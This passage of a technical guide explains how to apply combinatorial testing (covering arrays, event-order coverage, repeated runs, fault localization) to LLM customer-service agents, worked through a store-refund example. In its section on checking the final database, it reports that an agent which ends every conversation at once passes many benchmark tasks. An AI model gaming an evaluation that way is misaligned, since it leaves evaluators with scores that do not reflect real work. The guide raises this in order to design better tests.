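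A team can also use a higher strength for only some of its conditions. AETG first covers all combinations of the selected conditions, then uses them as partial seeds for the full table. PICT does this with *sub-models*, which are groups of conditions with their own strength. The example in pict-node's *Sub-models* groups the operating system and browser separately from the processor and memory.

This would be a sensible compromise for the store's twelve-condition model, because shipment, currency and promotion all affect the amount of a refund. These three conditions have four values each, so they form 64 triples and need at least 64 tests. An orthogonal array with 64 rows can include all those triples and cover every pair among up to 21 four-value conditions, so 64 conversations would be enough for the store's model.

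For ten conditions with five values each, the same approach needs 125 tests to cover all pairs and the triples of three selected conditions, compared with the 308 that Lei and colleagues' tool needed for all triples. The smaller set may miss a failure that depends on three conditions other than those selected. For example, if a failure needs a split order, a foreign currency and a particular payment method, the tests would cover each pair of those values but might never include all three together.

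## Turning a row of conditions into a test of an agent

A row of a covering array might contain only "split, all delivered; dollars; expired; both". To test an agent with it, the team has to create a matching order in the database, write the customer's side of the conversation and work out the correct refund. The team also needs some assurance that the row includes every condition that could change the answer.

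### Finding the conditions

A tool will generate tests from any input model, however incomplete, so the team should look for conditions in several places.

The written policy is a good place to start, because every "if" clause depends on at least one condition. In Yao and colleagues' simulated store, for example, customers can exchange an order only if its status is "delivered". Tool arguments suggest other conditions. That store's return tool accepts an order number, a list of items and one payment method, so a tester should ask what happens when a customer has paid with two. Database fields contain facts that customers rarely mention, such as the exchange rate on the day of purchase. Logged requests show what customers ask for, and past complaints may involve conditions that the policy leaves out.

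Even carefully written tests have omissions. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited the original τ-bench tasks and found that the customer's instructions lacked necessary detail in 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks. In one example, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file. The instructions don't specify which card to use, and the benchmark accepts only one of them.

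Full coverage can mean little when the model omits a condition. Suppose the store's nine tests cover all 54 pairs, but every test uses an order with no earlier returns. Adding "earlier return on the same order" to the model, with the values yes and no, creates 24 more pairs, so the same nine tests now cover only 66 of 78, or 85%. The 12 uncovered pairs all involve an earlier return. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* calls for evidence that tests cover the real-world conditions a system may encounter, and full coverage of a model that omits some of those conditions cannot provide that evidence.

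The team can check the model for missing conditions by describing a sample of logged requests using only the conditions in the model. If two requests have the same description but need different decisions, the model lacks a condition.

Language models can help with the first draft. Researchers at IBM found that language models easily supplied the conditions and values for common testing scenarios. Asking for further use cases then drew attention to possible interactions and constraints. This reduced the expertise needed to get started, but it produced only a basic test model for people to build on. People would still have to correct anything that depends on the store's own rules, such as whether it accepts gift cards on promotional orders.

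*From What to How* (2026), a study of a related task, also suggests that people should keep control of the design. The task was writing acceptance tests, which check whether software meets its requirements. Language models wrote more tests with logical errors when they had to design the tests themselves. For DeepSeek-R1-671B, 95% of the tests passed when the model worked alone and 99% passed when it received part of the design.

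### Grouping values that should have the same effect

The number of days since delivery could take hundreds of values, so the team has to group those that the store should treat alike. With a 30-day limit, days 0 to 30 form one group and all later days form another. A sensible set of tests would use day 10 and the days on either side of the limit, 30 and 31, because an agent that miscounts by one day could handle day 10 correctly and day 30 incorrectly.

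Two values belong together only if the same policy clause, the same tool code and the same calculation apply to both. Dollars and Swiss francs might belong together, but yen would not belong with them, because a refund in yen has no cents and needs different rounding.

Even a well-chosen group is less reliable for an agent than for ordinary software, because nobody can read a language model's code to confirm that it treats dollars and francs alike. The team can guard against this with little extra work by using dollars in some tests and francs in others. If only the tests with francs fail, it should put the two currencies in separate groups.

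### One complete test

None of the table's nine rows combines a fully delivered split order with dollars, an expired promotion and mixed payment, so the team might add that combination as a required test. The policy owner must first decide which of the six possible refunds is correct. Suppose the store refunds an item's share of the price paid, at the exchange rate on the purchase date, and divides the refund between the payment methods in the original proportions.

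Most of the row becomes database records, and the customer reveals only some of it.

| Value in the row | Database records | What the customer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Split, all delivered | Lamp and vase delivered 3 March; clock delivered 10 March | The order came in two boxes |
| Dollars | $1.10 per euro on 24 February; $1.20 on 20 March | Nothing about exchange rates |
| Expired promotion | €20 off orders of €100 or more; ended 28 February | The discount, but only if asked |
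| Both payment methods | $70.40 by card; $17.60 by gift card | The refund should go back "the way I paid" |

The team then fills in everything that the row leaves open.

| Part of the test | Contents |
|---|---|
| Date of the conversation | 20 March |
| Order 5120, placed 24 February | Lamp €40, clock €40, vase €20; $88.00 paid after the discount; no earlier returns |
| Customer's hidden instructions | You are Dana Reyes. You want to return the clock because you don't like it. Give your order number when asked. You want a refund, not an exchange. Agree to the amount the agent offers. |
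| Wording | Brief and informal |
| Opening message | "Hi, my order came in two boxes and I don't like the clock. Can I send it back?" |
| Expected records | One return, for the clock; $28.16 to the card and $7.04 to the gift card; no other changes |
| Expected conversation | The agent states both amounts and gets the customer's agreement before recording the return |

The clock makes up 40% of the order, so the refund is 40% of $88.00, or $35.20. The customer paid 80% by card, so $28.16 goes back to the card and $7.04 to the gift card.

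Yao and colleagues write the customer's instructions so that only one final database is correct. If Dana's instructions left out where the refund should go, she might ask for it on the card in one run and on the gift card in another. The test would then produce different results even if the agent behaved perfectly.

The numbers in a test need to be chosen as carefully as the instructions. In this test, a total refund of $44.00 means the agent ignored the discount, $38.40 means it used the later exchange rate, and $34.40 means it converted the price and the discount at different rates. If the exchange rate had been $1.10 on both dates, the last two mistakes would also have produced the correct total of $35.20, and an agent that made either one would have passed. The table would still have listed the combination as covered.

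### Checking that the conversation matches the row

A team can write a few opening messages by hand, but a larger table requires a language model to write them. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, removes incompatible features from a row, inserts the rest into a prompt and has a model write the message. Given a row with a bar, Italian food, a rating of 4 and a polite tone, the model wrote "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". The features can also include deliberate errors in the text.

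When a model writes the customer's message from a row, it can drop a value or add one. It might turn "two boxes" into "my box", or explain the return by saying that the clock arrived broken, which could change which refund rules apply. To catch this, the team can give the message to a second model that has not seen the row and have it list every condition the customer mentions. A program then compares the list with the facts the customer was supposed to reveal. People should review the mismatches and a sample of the matches, since both models might misread a phrase in the same way. For order numbers and amounts, a text search is enough.

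Changing single words carries a similar risk. In 2023, Garn, Kampel and Leithner treated each word of a sentence as a condition and its synonyms as the values. They took yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark, generated new sentences that covered every pair of synonyms, and gave them to two models, T5 and LLaMA. They assumed that the meaning had not changed, so they kept the original answer as the expected outcome for each new sentence. That assumption could easily fail in a shop. "Refund" and "credit" are near-synonyms, but a customer who asks for a credit may receive a gift card.

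The rest of the conversation needs checking too. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), τ-bench instructs its simulated customers to reveal information gradually and not to make things up. But Jain and Sandhu (2026) found in *UserProxyBench* that the customer had departed from its instructions in 24.4% of successful conversations, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. This had little effect on the scores, but the agents made about one fewer tool call on average. For example, if Dana volunteers that she paid $17.60 by gift card, the test can't show whether the agent would have looked that up.

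Serious errors may be much rarer. Two customer-service specialists read 194 conversations for *τ-Knowledge* (2026) and found only four in which the customer's behaviour could have stopped a correct agent from succeeding. Even so, Jain and Sandhu found that the average score changed by 15.2 percentage points when they kept the same agent and changed only the model that played the customer. A team that compares two agents should therefore use the same simulated customer for both.

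Having people play the customer does not remove the problem. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), the agent succeeded in 61% of conversations with human customers on τ²-Bench, or 75% after excluding failures caused by the customer or the test environment, so the agent caused only about half of the failures. A language model judged what caused the failures, but a researcher who checked its final batch of 100 labels changed only one.

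### The order in which facts appear

A more talkative customer might mention all four facts about the purchase: the two boxes, the dollars, the discount and the gift card. These can come in 24 orders, and an ordinary covering array does not control which one occurs. A *sequence covering array* is a set of tests that together put any t events in every possible order. Six tests are enough to cover every order of any three of the four facts.

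| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boxes | Gift card | Dollars | Discount |
| 2 | Dollars | Boxes | Discount | Gift card |
| 3 | Dollars | Gift card | Discount | Boxes |
| 4 | Discount | Boxes | Dollars | Gift card |
| 5 | Discount | Gift card | Dollars | Boxes |
| 6 | Gift card | Boxes | Discount | Dollars |

The facts do not have to be next to each other. Test 1 covers the order "boxes, dollars, discount" even though the gift card comes in between. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* gives an empirical reason for this definition. In failure reports that involved sequences, the failure usually depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another.

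Any sequence of events and its reverse cover both orders of every pair, so testing pairs takes two tests. For ten events, NIST's library has a set of 14 tests that covers every order of any three events, and a set of 72 that covers every order of any four. Ten events have 3.6 million possible sequences.

*Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) describes a method of testing the order of events, developed for a system that connected five devices to a laptop. Its eight steps had 40,320 possible orders, of which about 7,000 were valid and distinct. The team started with 12 tests that covered every order of any three steps, excluding the step of starting the laptop. Six of the tests were invalid because they ran a scan before opening the application, so the team swapped those steps or wrote valid variations. The tests found several errors that the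 order of two steps alone could not explain. Conversations have similar constraints on order, since a customer cannot agree to a refund before the agent has offered one.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applied the same six-row design to multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 1,465 questions from eight subjects of the MMLU benchmark, first with the four answers in their original order and then in each of the six new orders. A question failed if the model changed its original answer in any of the new orders, so a question passed even if the model chose the same wrong answer every time.

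| Subject | Correct in the original order | At least one of six answers changed | At least three changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 88% | 21% | 10% |
| US foreign policy | 86% | 29% | 13% |
| Geography | 83% | 30% | 14% |
| Prehistory | 73% | 45% | 26% |
| Philosophy | 72% | 50% | 25% |
| Business ethics | 63% | 63% | 39% |
| College computer science | 54% | 79% | 51% |
| Algebra | 21% | 98% | 85% |

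For four of the subjects, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried all 23 other orders. The six tests had found 78% to 100% of the questions that failed in this larger set, with about a quarter of the work.

The results are weaker evidence about order itself. The model's answers changed more often in subjects where it was less accurate, as one would expect if it was often guessing. A model that guessed at random would choose the same answer in all seven versions only once in 4,096 questions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes gave different answers when the order stayed the same, so some of the changes would have happened without any reordering.

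The design also covers the answers' relative order but not their positions. None of the seven versions puts the original answer A or D third, or the original answer C second. The tests could therefore miss a problem that occurs only when the correct answer is in a particular position.

Results for newer models are mixed. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reordered the rules and facts in reasoning problems for four models, including GPT-5-mini, and found no change beyond the normal variation between runs. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) found that reordering the turns of artificial dialogues changed 8.5% to 18.5% of two models' answers. Reordering the tool descriptions changed none of 200 results when the right tool was clear, but it changed more than half on a harder set. Order may therefore matter most when the model is unsure, as it could be with a rare combination.

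Random ordering can also produce unnatural conversations. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) restored a logical order to facts that an earlier experiment had shuffled, because the shuffling could have confused the models. A store should likewise exclude sequences that no customer would use.

Running each of the store's nine tests in all six orders would take 54 conversations. If the order is treated as a fifth condition with six values, 18 tests can cover every pair of values, including each order with every shipment, currency, promotion and payment method.

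### Working out the expected outcome

A store will probably spend more on working out the correct refunds than on running the tests. Running 64 conversations costs about $39 at Yao and colleagues' price. If the policy owner needs ten minutes to work out each refund, all 64 take almost 11 hours.

A decision table reduces this work by listing the outcome for each group of requests that the store treats alike. Nine lines would cover the store's 81 combinations. Three of those lines might read as follows.

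| Shipment | Currency | Promotion | Payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parcel in transit | Any | Any | Any | No refund yet |
| Everything delivered | Euros | None | One method | List price to that method |
| Everything delivered | Dollars or yen | Running or expired | Both | Share of the price paid, at the purchase-date rate, divided as the customer paid |

The first line alone settles 27 combinations. Writing the table forces the policy owner to resolve gaps in the policy before anyone blames the agent for them. Ideally, two people fill it in separately. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) had three data engineers independently work out the answers to 30 disputed benchmark items. They agreed so rarely that the researchers removed the items instead of choosing new answers. If two managers disagree about a refund, the store has found a gap in its policy without running a test.

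Once the table is complete, a short *reference program* can calculate the exact amounts. For a promotional order, it divides the item's list price by the total list price and multiplies the result by the amount charged. The program can do this for thousands of orders with little computation, but it will also repeat any mistake in its rules. Someone other than the author of the returns tool should write it, or both programs may contain the same mistake.

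τ²-Bench's telephone-support tasks use a similar method. According to *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, an unofficial guide to the benchmark, a program generates the steps that repair each combination of faults and checks them in a fresh copy of the simulated system. This is easier than calculating a refund, because running the repair shows whether it worked. No simulation can show which of six refunds a store intended.

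### Checking the final database

The team still has to compare the expected outcome with what the agent did. Yao and colleagues compare the final database with the correct one and, for some tasks, search the agent's messages for required text. The agent can look up orders in any sequence and phrase its replies freely, as long as it makes the right changes. This check is fast and objective, but it can miss a broken rule. For example, if the agent recorded Dana's return without asking for her agreement, the final database would still be correct.

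An agent can also pass by doing nothing when the correct response is a refusal. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that immediately ended every conversation passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. Three of the store's nine tests call for a refusal because the parcel is in transit, so the same agent would score 33%. Those tests should also require the agent to look up the order and explain why the customer has to wait.

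Errors in the answer key also make the comparison less reliable. Princeton left out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because of grading and specification problems, such as wrong passenger details, cancellations that the policy forbids and requests for dates that have already passed. The highest success rate in Princeton's results is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the remaining 26, though some of the excluded tasks may also have been harder.

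Some answer keys were wrong because they accepted only one of several correct results. In one task, the customer cancels a trip and books another. The key required a booking with no checked bags, although the policy also allowed three, six or nine. Cuadron and colleagues replaced the single answer with a list of acceptable ones.

These corrections moved GPT-5 from last to first among the three models. On the original airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.3%, Qwen3-Thinking 49.3% and GPT-5 45.3%. After Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers and clarified the instructions, GPT-5 scored 78.9%, Claude 72.1% and Qwen 58.5%.

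Yao and colleagues had tried to prevent such errors by running each retail task more than 40 times and examining those that the agent rarely or never passed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends treating a task with no passes in many attempts as a sign of a broken test. But this cannot reveal an error in the answer key if agents often make the same error. Yao and colleagues also let people create the answer key by copying and editing an agent's actions, which saves time but could turn the agent's mistake into the expected outcome. The team should therefore check some of the tests that agents pass, too.

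### Comparing two tests when the exact answer is unknown

Sometimes the team knows how two results should relate without knowing either one. For example, Dana should receive the same refund if her order arrives in one parcel instead of two. Paying entirely by card should change where the money goes but not the total. Doubling every price and the discount should double the refund. If the agent's answers break one of these relations, the team knows that at least one is wrong without calculating the correct amount.

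These relations still depend on the policy. Under the rule chosen here, returning the lamp and the clock separately should give the same total as returning them together. This would not hold if the store withdrew the discount as soon as the remaining order fell below €100.

The method also misses consistent mistakes. An agent that always ignores the discount would refund $44.00 for the clock whether it came in one parcel or two, and would pass that comparison. The method is therefore best suited to variations in wording and order, after the reference program has supplied the correct amount for at least one version. A failed comparison needs repeated runs, because an agent can give different answers to the same request.

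## Repeating tests and tracing a failure to its combination

A covering array guarantees that every pair of values appears in at least one test. This is usually enough to expose a faulty pair in ordinary software, because a program normally gives the same result for the same input. But an agent can handle the same request correctly in one conversation and wrongly in the next, so a test can contain a faulty pair and still pass by luck.

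If a request fails with probability q each time, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in r runs is

1 − (1 − q)ʳ.

| Failure rate (q) | Chance of detection in 1 run | In 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 299 |

Some tests of ordinary software, which programmers call *flaky*, also pass on some runs and fail on others without any change to the program. According to *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023), finding half of the flaky tests in a collection takes at least 100 reruns on average.

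Repeated runs of an agent may not be independent, because they can share hidden conditions such as the state of a cache (*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, 2026). Suppose a provider operates two versions of a model, one that fails a given request 40% of the time and one that never fails it, and assigns each testing session to one of them at random. The average failure rate is 20%, but ten runs in the same session have only a 50% chance of detecting the failure, because half of all sessions use the version that never fails. Ten runs in separate sessions would have an 89% chance.

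Data left over from one run can also affect the next. If the first run records a return and the second uses the same order, the agent should refuse the second request. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends starting every run from exactly the same state, which for the store means a fresh copy of the database.

### Two ways to spend 81 runs

Suppose the store can run 81 test conversations. It could run its nine pairwise tests nine times each, or run all 81 possible requests once. Under either plan, a particular pair of values appears in nine conversations, because it is in one of the nine pairwise tests and in nine of the 81 requests. If an agent fails 20% of the time on that pair, both plans have an 87% chance of detecting the failure at least once.

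The plans' chances of detection differ when the failure needs three values. The nine tests contain only a third of the triples, so repeating them would never detect the other two-thirds of the possible failures. Averaged over all triples, the chance of detection is a third of 87%, or 29%. In the other plan, each triple appears in three of the 81 requests, which gives a 49% chance of detection.

| Plan | Expected outcomes to work out | Failing pair | Failing triple | Failure that needs all four values |
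|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pairwise tests, nine times each | 9 | 87% | 29% | 10% |
| 27 tests that cover every triple, three times each | 27 | 87% | 49% | 16% |
| All 81 requests, once each | 81 | 87% | 49% | 20% |

Changing the other conditions therefore repeats the pair as well as rerunning the same test does, and it also tries new triples without adding runs. The 27-test plan is a good compromise because it detects pairs and triples as often as the full set but needs only a third as many expected outcomes.

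Varying the tests also helps when a correct refusal hides a fault. In test 8, the agent correctly refuses the request before calculating a refund, so repeating the test can't reveal a fault in that calculation. In the full set, six of the nine requests with dollars and a running promotion have no parcel in transit, so together they have a 74% chance of revealing a fault that occurs 20% of the time.

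*Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) notes that the usual definition of a covering array, which requires each combination to appear at least once, assumes a deterministic system. The paper instead requires each combination to appear at least λ times. Repeated rows count towards λ, so the first and last plans both have λ = 9 for pairs. Only the full set also has λ = 3 for triples.

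For the store's larger model, with twelve conditions of four values each, the 64-row orthogonal array contains every pair four times. One pass through it has a 59% chance of detecting a pair that fails 20% of the time. Four passes raise this to 97% and cost about $156 at $0.61 per conversation. The store could change the wording or the order of the facts on each pass.

Repeating the same test is still useful for measuring how often one request fails. If the agent fails one of 81 different requests, the store can't tell whether that request always fails or rarely does. Two failures in nine runs of the same request show that the failure is intermittent. Repeating a test also doesn't require the store to define a new expected outcome, and it gives a fair comparison between two versions of an agent.

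### Measuring consistency

Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k*, a measure of consistency. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, averaged over tasks. For a single request with failure rate q, pass^k is (1 − q)ᵏ, so the chance of detecting the failure in k runs is 1 minus pass^k. Another measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits programming tasks, where automatic checks can pick out a working attempt, but it does not suit refunds, because a store cannot issue several and keep only the correct one.

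If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Eight successes in ten runs give an estimated pass^3 of 56 ÷ 120, or 47%.

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the simulated store's tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally difficult, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The agent must therefore have handled some tasks almost perfectly and failed others much more often than its average of 39%.

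Newer models differ greatly in this respect. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed every time | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
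| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average score, but Kimi-K3's results varied between runs on more than three times as many tasks. One run of each test would reveal all 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never passed, while finding many of Kimi-K3's failures would take repeated runs. A store therefore can't use an agent's average score to choose the number of repetitions. However, some of the variation may come from technical errors unrelated to the models, which Li and colleagues counted as failures.

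A small set of tests gives a poor estimate of pass^k. On the Chinese chess benchmark in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass^3 of 5.9% over 119 positions, but its pass^3 was zero in about half of the random subsets of ten positions.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines repeated runs with reworded tasks and tool errors. It has 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested two types of agent on both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, at three levels of rewording, with and without tool errors such as timeouts, and ran each version twice. This took 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs compared different kinds of tool error, for a total of 1,280.

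Rewording the requests reduced Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. In the most heavily reworded requests, customers included irrelevant details and corrected themselves partway through. Repeating the tests with only the original wording would have missed much of this decline.

The evidence from identical repetitions is more limited. With no tool errors, one type of agent succeeded in 87.5% of single runs on the shopping tasks, and in both of two runs 75% of the time. Those figures imply that no request failed twice. But with five tasks in each area, one or two runs can change the percentages considerably. Gupta states that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20–40%, whereas the largest gap between single-run and two-run success in the results by area is 12.5 percentage points. More than two repetitions might show a larger gap.

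### Deciding when to stop

Running a test a fixed number of times can waste money if the answer becomes clear early. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a testing method with three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. An agent passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required level, and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the requirement is 85%, an agent with 90 successes in 100 runs gets an inconclusive verdict, because the interval extends down to 83%. With 180 successes in 200 runs, it passes.

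To reduce the number of runs, Bhardwaj uses a sequential test, which updates a score after every run and stops when the score reaches a limit. Suppose the store wants to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one, with a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. Each success moves the score slightly towards a pass, and one failure cancels about six successes. If the first twenty runs all succeed, the agent passes and testing stops.

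The whole study used 7,605 runs of five models in online shopping, customer support and programming, and cost $227. In the comparison of testing methods, the sequential test stopped after an average of 22 runs, 78% fewer than the fixed 100. However, the agents succeeded in every run, and Bhardwaj had not introduced any faults. An agent that sometimes fails takes more runs to judge. In the example above, an agent with a true success rate of 90% would need a little over 50 runs on average.

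Bhardwaj also compared patterns of behaviour, such as which tools an agent used and how many steps it took. This method detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass-or-fail results detected none because the success rate never changed. A store could use such a comparison to notice that its agent has stopped looking up exchange rates, but different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong. The full system reached a 100% saving by analysing stored records instead of making new runs. Stored records can't show whether a changed agent still works because, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, none exist yet for the new version.

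### From a failed test to a pair

Once a test fails, the store needs to find which values caused it. Suppose the agent wrongly checks whether a promotion was running when the last parcel arrived, instead of when the customer ordered. If the second parcel of a split order arrives after the promotion ends, the agent ignores the discount. In the nine-row table, only test 6 fails. It covers a fully delivered split order in yen, with an expired promotion and payment by card.

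Suppose for now that the agent makes this mistake every time. Each of the four values in test 6 also appears in two tests that passed, so none causes the failure alone. But every pair in the table appears only once, so the other tests can't rule out any of the six pairs in test 6. The failure might also need three or all four of the values.

The store can narrow this down by replacing one value at a time with an ordinary one and leaving the rest of test 6 unchanged. Card payment is already ordinary, so the store changes it to a gift card.

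| Change to test 6 | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One parcel instead of a split order | Correct | The split order is needed |
| Euros instead of yen | Wrong | Yen is not needed |
| No promotion instead of an expired one | Correct | The expired promotion is needed |
| Gift card instead of card | Wrong | The card is not needed |

Four extra tests identify the split order and the expired promotion as the cause. To confirm this, the store can keep those two values and change the other two, for example to dollars and mixed payment, and the request should still fail. This method saves more work in the larger model, where a failed test contains 66 pairs but only twelve values to replace.

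Replacing one value at a time can give confusing results if the test contains two separate faults. If yen paid by card also caused a failure, replacing any one value would leave one of the faulty pairs in place, so all four changed requests would fail. A replacement can also introduce a new faulty pair. The size of the wrong refund often reveals this, because different mistakes usually produce different amounts.

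### When the failure comes and goes

Now suppose the agent makes the mistake in only 20% of conversations. The requests with euros and with a gift card still contain the faulty pair, but each has an 80% chance of passing. If the store runs each changed request once, it has only a 4% chance of seeing both fail and identifying the correct pair. There is a 32% chance that exactly one passes, which makes the failure appear to need three values, and a 64% chance that both pass, in which case every change seems to fix the problem and the failure appears to need all four.

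Running each changed request 17 times gives a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure with euros and at least one with a gift card. This takes 68 conversations and costs about $41. The store could run fewer conversations by changing currency and payment together, because a single failure would then rule out both.

More runs also produce more unrelated failures. If the agent fails 3% of all requests for other reasons, and the two changed requests without the faulty pair are run 17 times each, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will still fail at least once. So the store should count only failures with the same mistake, here a refund that ignores the discount. If it can't tell the mistakes apart, it has to compare failure rates. Bhardwaj's formula gives 57 runs of each request to distinguish a 3% failure rate from a 20% one.

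The original failure could also be unrelated to any combination. With a 3% background failure rate, one pass through the 64-row table has an 86% chance of producing at least one such failure, so rerunning a failed test before looking for a cause is sensible. Ten more runs have an 89% chance of showing another failure if the true rate is 20%, but only a 26% chance if it is 3%.

### Published methods and their assumptions

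Replacing values in a failed test is an established technique. *Locating minimal fault interaction in combinatorial testing* describes Zeller and Hildebrandt's *delta debugging*, which changes parts of a failing input and treats them as irrelevant if the failure remains. A later method, FIC, does the same with one condition at a time.

Ghandehari, Lei and colleagues, in *A Combinatorial Testing-Based Approach to Fault Localization*, start from the results of a whole covering array. Their method, BEN, works as follows:

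1. List every combination of the chosen size that appears only in failed tests.
2. Rank these combinations, giving preference to those whose own values look suspicious and whose accompanying values do not.
3. Write new tests that contain the highest-ranked combinations alongside the least suspicious other values.
4. If every new test with a combination fails, report that combination as the cause. Otherwise, add the results and rank the remaining combinations again.
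5. If no combination of that size remains, look for one with an additional value.

BEN then compares a failed test with very similar tests that passed to find the faulty lines of code. Ghandehari and colleagues tried it on four faulty versions of the search program grep, starting with 121 pairwise tests and adding an average of 17.5 more. A programmer then had to examine only 0.64% of the code to find the fault. The second stage could help with a faulty returns tool, but a language model has no equivalent lines of code to rank.

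The method requires an input model, a way to recognise failures, and at least one passed and one failed test. It also assumes that the same test always gives the same result. An agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on another, so BEN would rule out a faulty pair as soon as one request containing it passed. If the store ran all 81 requests once and the pair caused a failure 20% of the time, BEN would mark the pair as suspicious only if all nine requests containing it failed. The chance of that is about 1 in 2 million, so running more requests would make the method less likely to find the pair.

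A store could adapt BEN by running every test 14 times and counting it as failed if the same mistake appeared at least once. Each test with the faulty pair would then count as failed 95% of the time. But a search that takes 17.5 extra tests would then require 245 extra conversations.

Other researchers design the original table so that its results identify the cause without further tests. In a *locating array*, each possible faulty combination appears in a different set of tests. The nine-row table is not a locating array, because all six pairs in test 6 appear only in that test. The 27-row table that covers every triple can locate a single faulty pair, because each of the 54 pairs appears in its own set of three tests, and the three failed tests would identify it.

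*Detecting arrays* have a related, stricter structure. *Optimum mixed level detecting arrays* (2014) states the assumption behind them, that a test fails if and only if it contains a faulty combination. An agent that fails only 20% of the time when the combination is present would produce all three failures in the 27-row table less than 1% of the time.

*Efficient and Guaranteed Detection of t-Way Failure-Inducing Combinations* (Arcaini, Gargantini and Radavelli, 2019) describes a method that chooses tests adaptively to locate every faulty combination up to a size the user selects. This is useful when a system has several faults, but a test that passes by chance could still mislead the search. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) found a similar problem in the search for faulty code, where inconsistent test results also made the list of likely causes inconsistent.

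The same uncertainty affects repairs. Suppose the store corrects its instructions about promotions and test 6 then passes ten times. An agent that still fails as often as before would have an 11% chance of producing those results. With fourteen passes, that chance falls to about 4%. The store should also rerun the rest of its table, because the agent reads the new instructions in every conversation and may apply them to requests it previously handled correctly.

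## Covering arrays compared with random and guided search

A covering array takes some effort to build, so it should find more failures than simpler methods do. The simplest alternative is to generate requests at random, with every value of a condition equally likely. Rare combinations then come up more often than they would in a sample of past returns from the logs. For example, a fully delivered split order in dollars with an expired promotion makes up 1 in 2,500 of the store's returns, but 1 in 27 of the requests generated this way.

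### Random tests of the same size

A random request has a 1 in 9 chance of containing a particular pair of values. Nine random requests have a 65% chance (1 − (8/9)⁹) of including it at least once, so on average they cover 65% of the pairs. For triples, the figure is 29% (1 − (26/27)⁹). The nine-row table covers 100% of the pairs and 33% of the triples, so it is much better at finding failures that need two values but only slightly better at finding those that need three.

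In general, r random tests have a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/vᵗ)ʳ

of including a particular combination of t values, if each condition has v values. Arcuri and Briand (2012) studied this comparison in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing*. With vᵗ tests, the fewest that any covering array can have, the chance is always at least 63%. Covering arrays for many conditions are longer than this minimum, so the same number of random tests does better. Arcuri and Briand concluded that random testing becomes almost as effective as combinatorial testing as the number of conditions grows.

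The tables that Lei and colleagues generated for ten conditions with five values each show the effect.

| Combinations to cover | Tests in the covering array | Average coverage of as many random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Store's four conditions, pairs | 9 | 65% |
| Store's four conditions, triples | 27 | 64% |
| Ten conditions, pairs | 48 | 86% |
| Ten conditions, triples | 308 | 92% |
| Ten conditions, 4-way | 1,843 | 95% |

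Even at 95%, the random tests would miss nearly 6,900 of the 131,250 4-way combinations, and nobody could choose which ones. Closing the gap with more random tests is also slow. The store would need 34 random requests instead of nine to bring the average number of missing pairs below one.

Constraints can make random testing much worse, as Arcuri and Briand also found. Suppose the store's twelve-condition model includes an old membership tier that allows only one value for each of six other conditions. Only 1,024 of the 12.6 million possible requests then involve that tier. If the team draws 64 requests uniformly at random from these 12.6 million, the chance of including the tier is about 0.5%, whereas every pairwise table must include it. A generator that chooses a membership tier before the other conditions would avoid this problem.

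Random tests can catch a fault that a pairwise table misses. In Halin and colleagues' study of JHipster, the 41 pairwise configurations missed the fault that needed four options, while 41 random ones would have had a 91% chance of including it. But the random ones might have missed some of the five faulty pairs.

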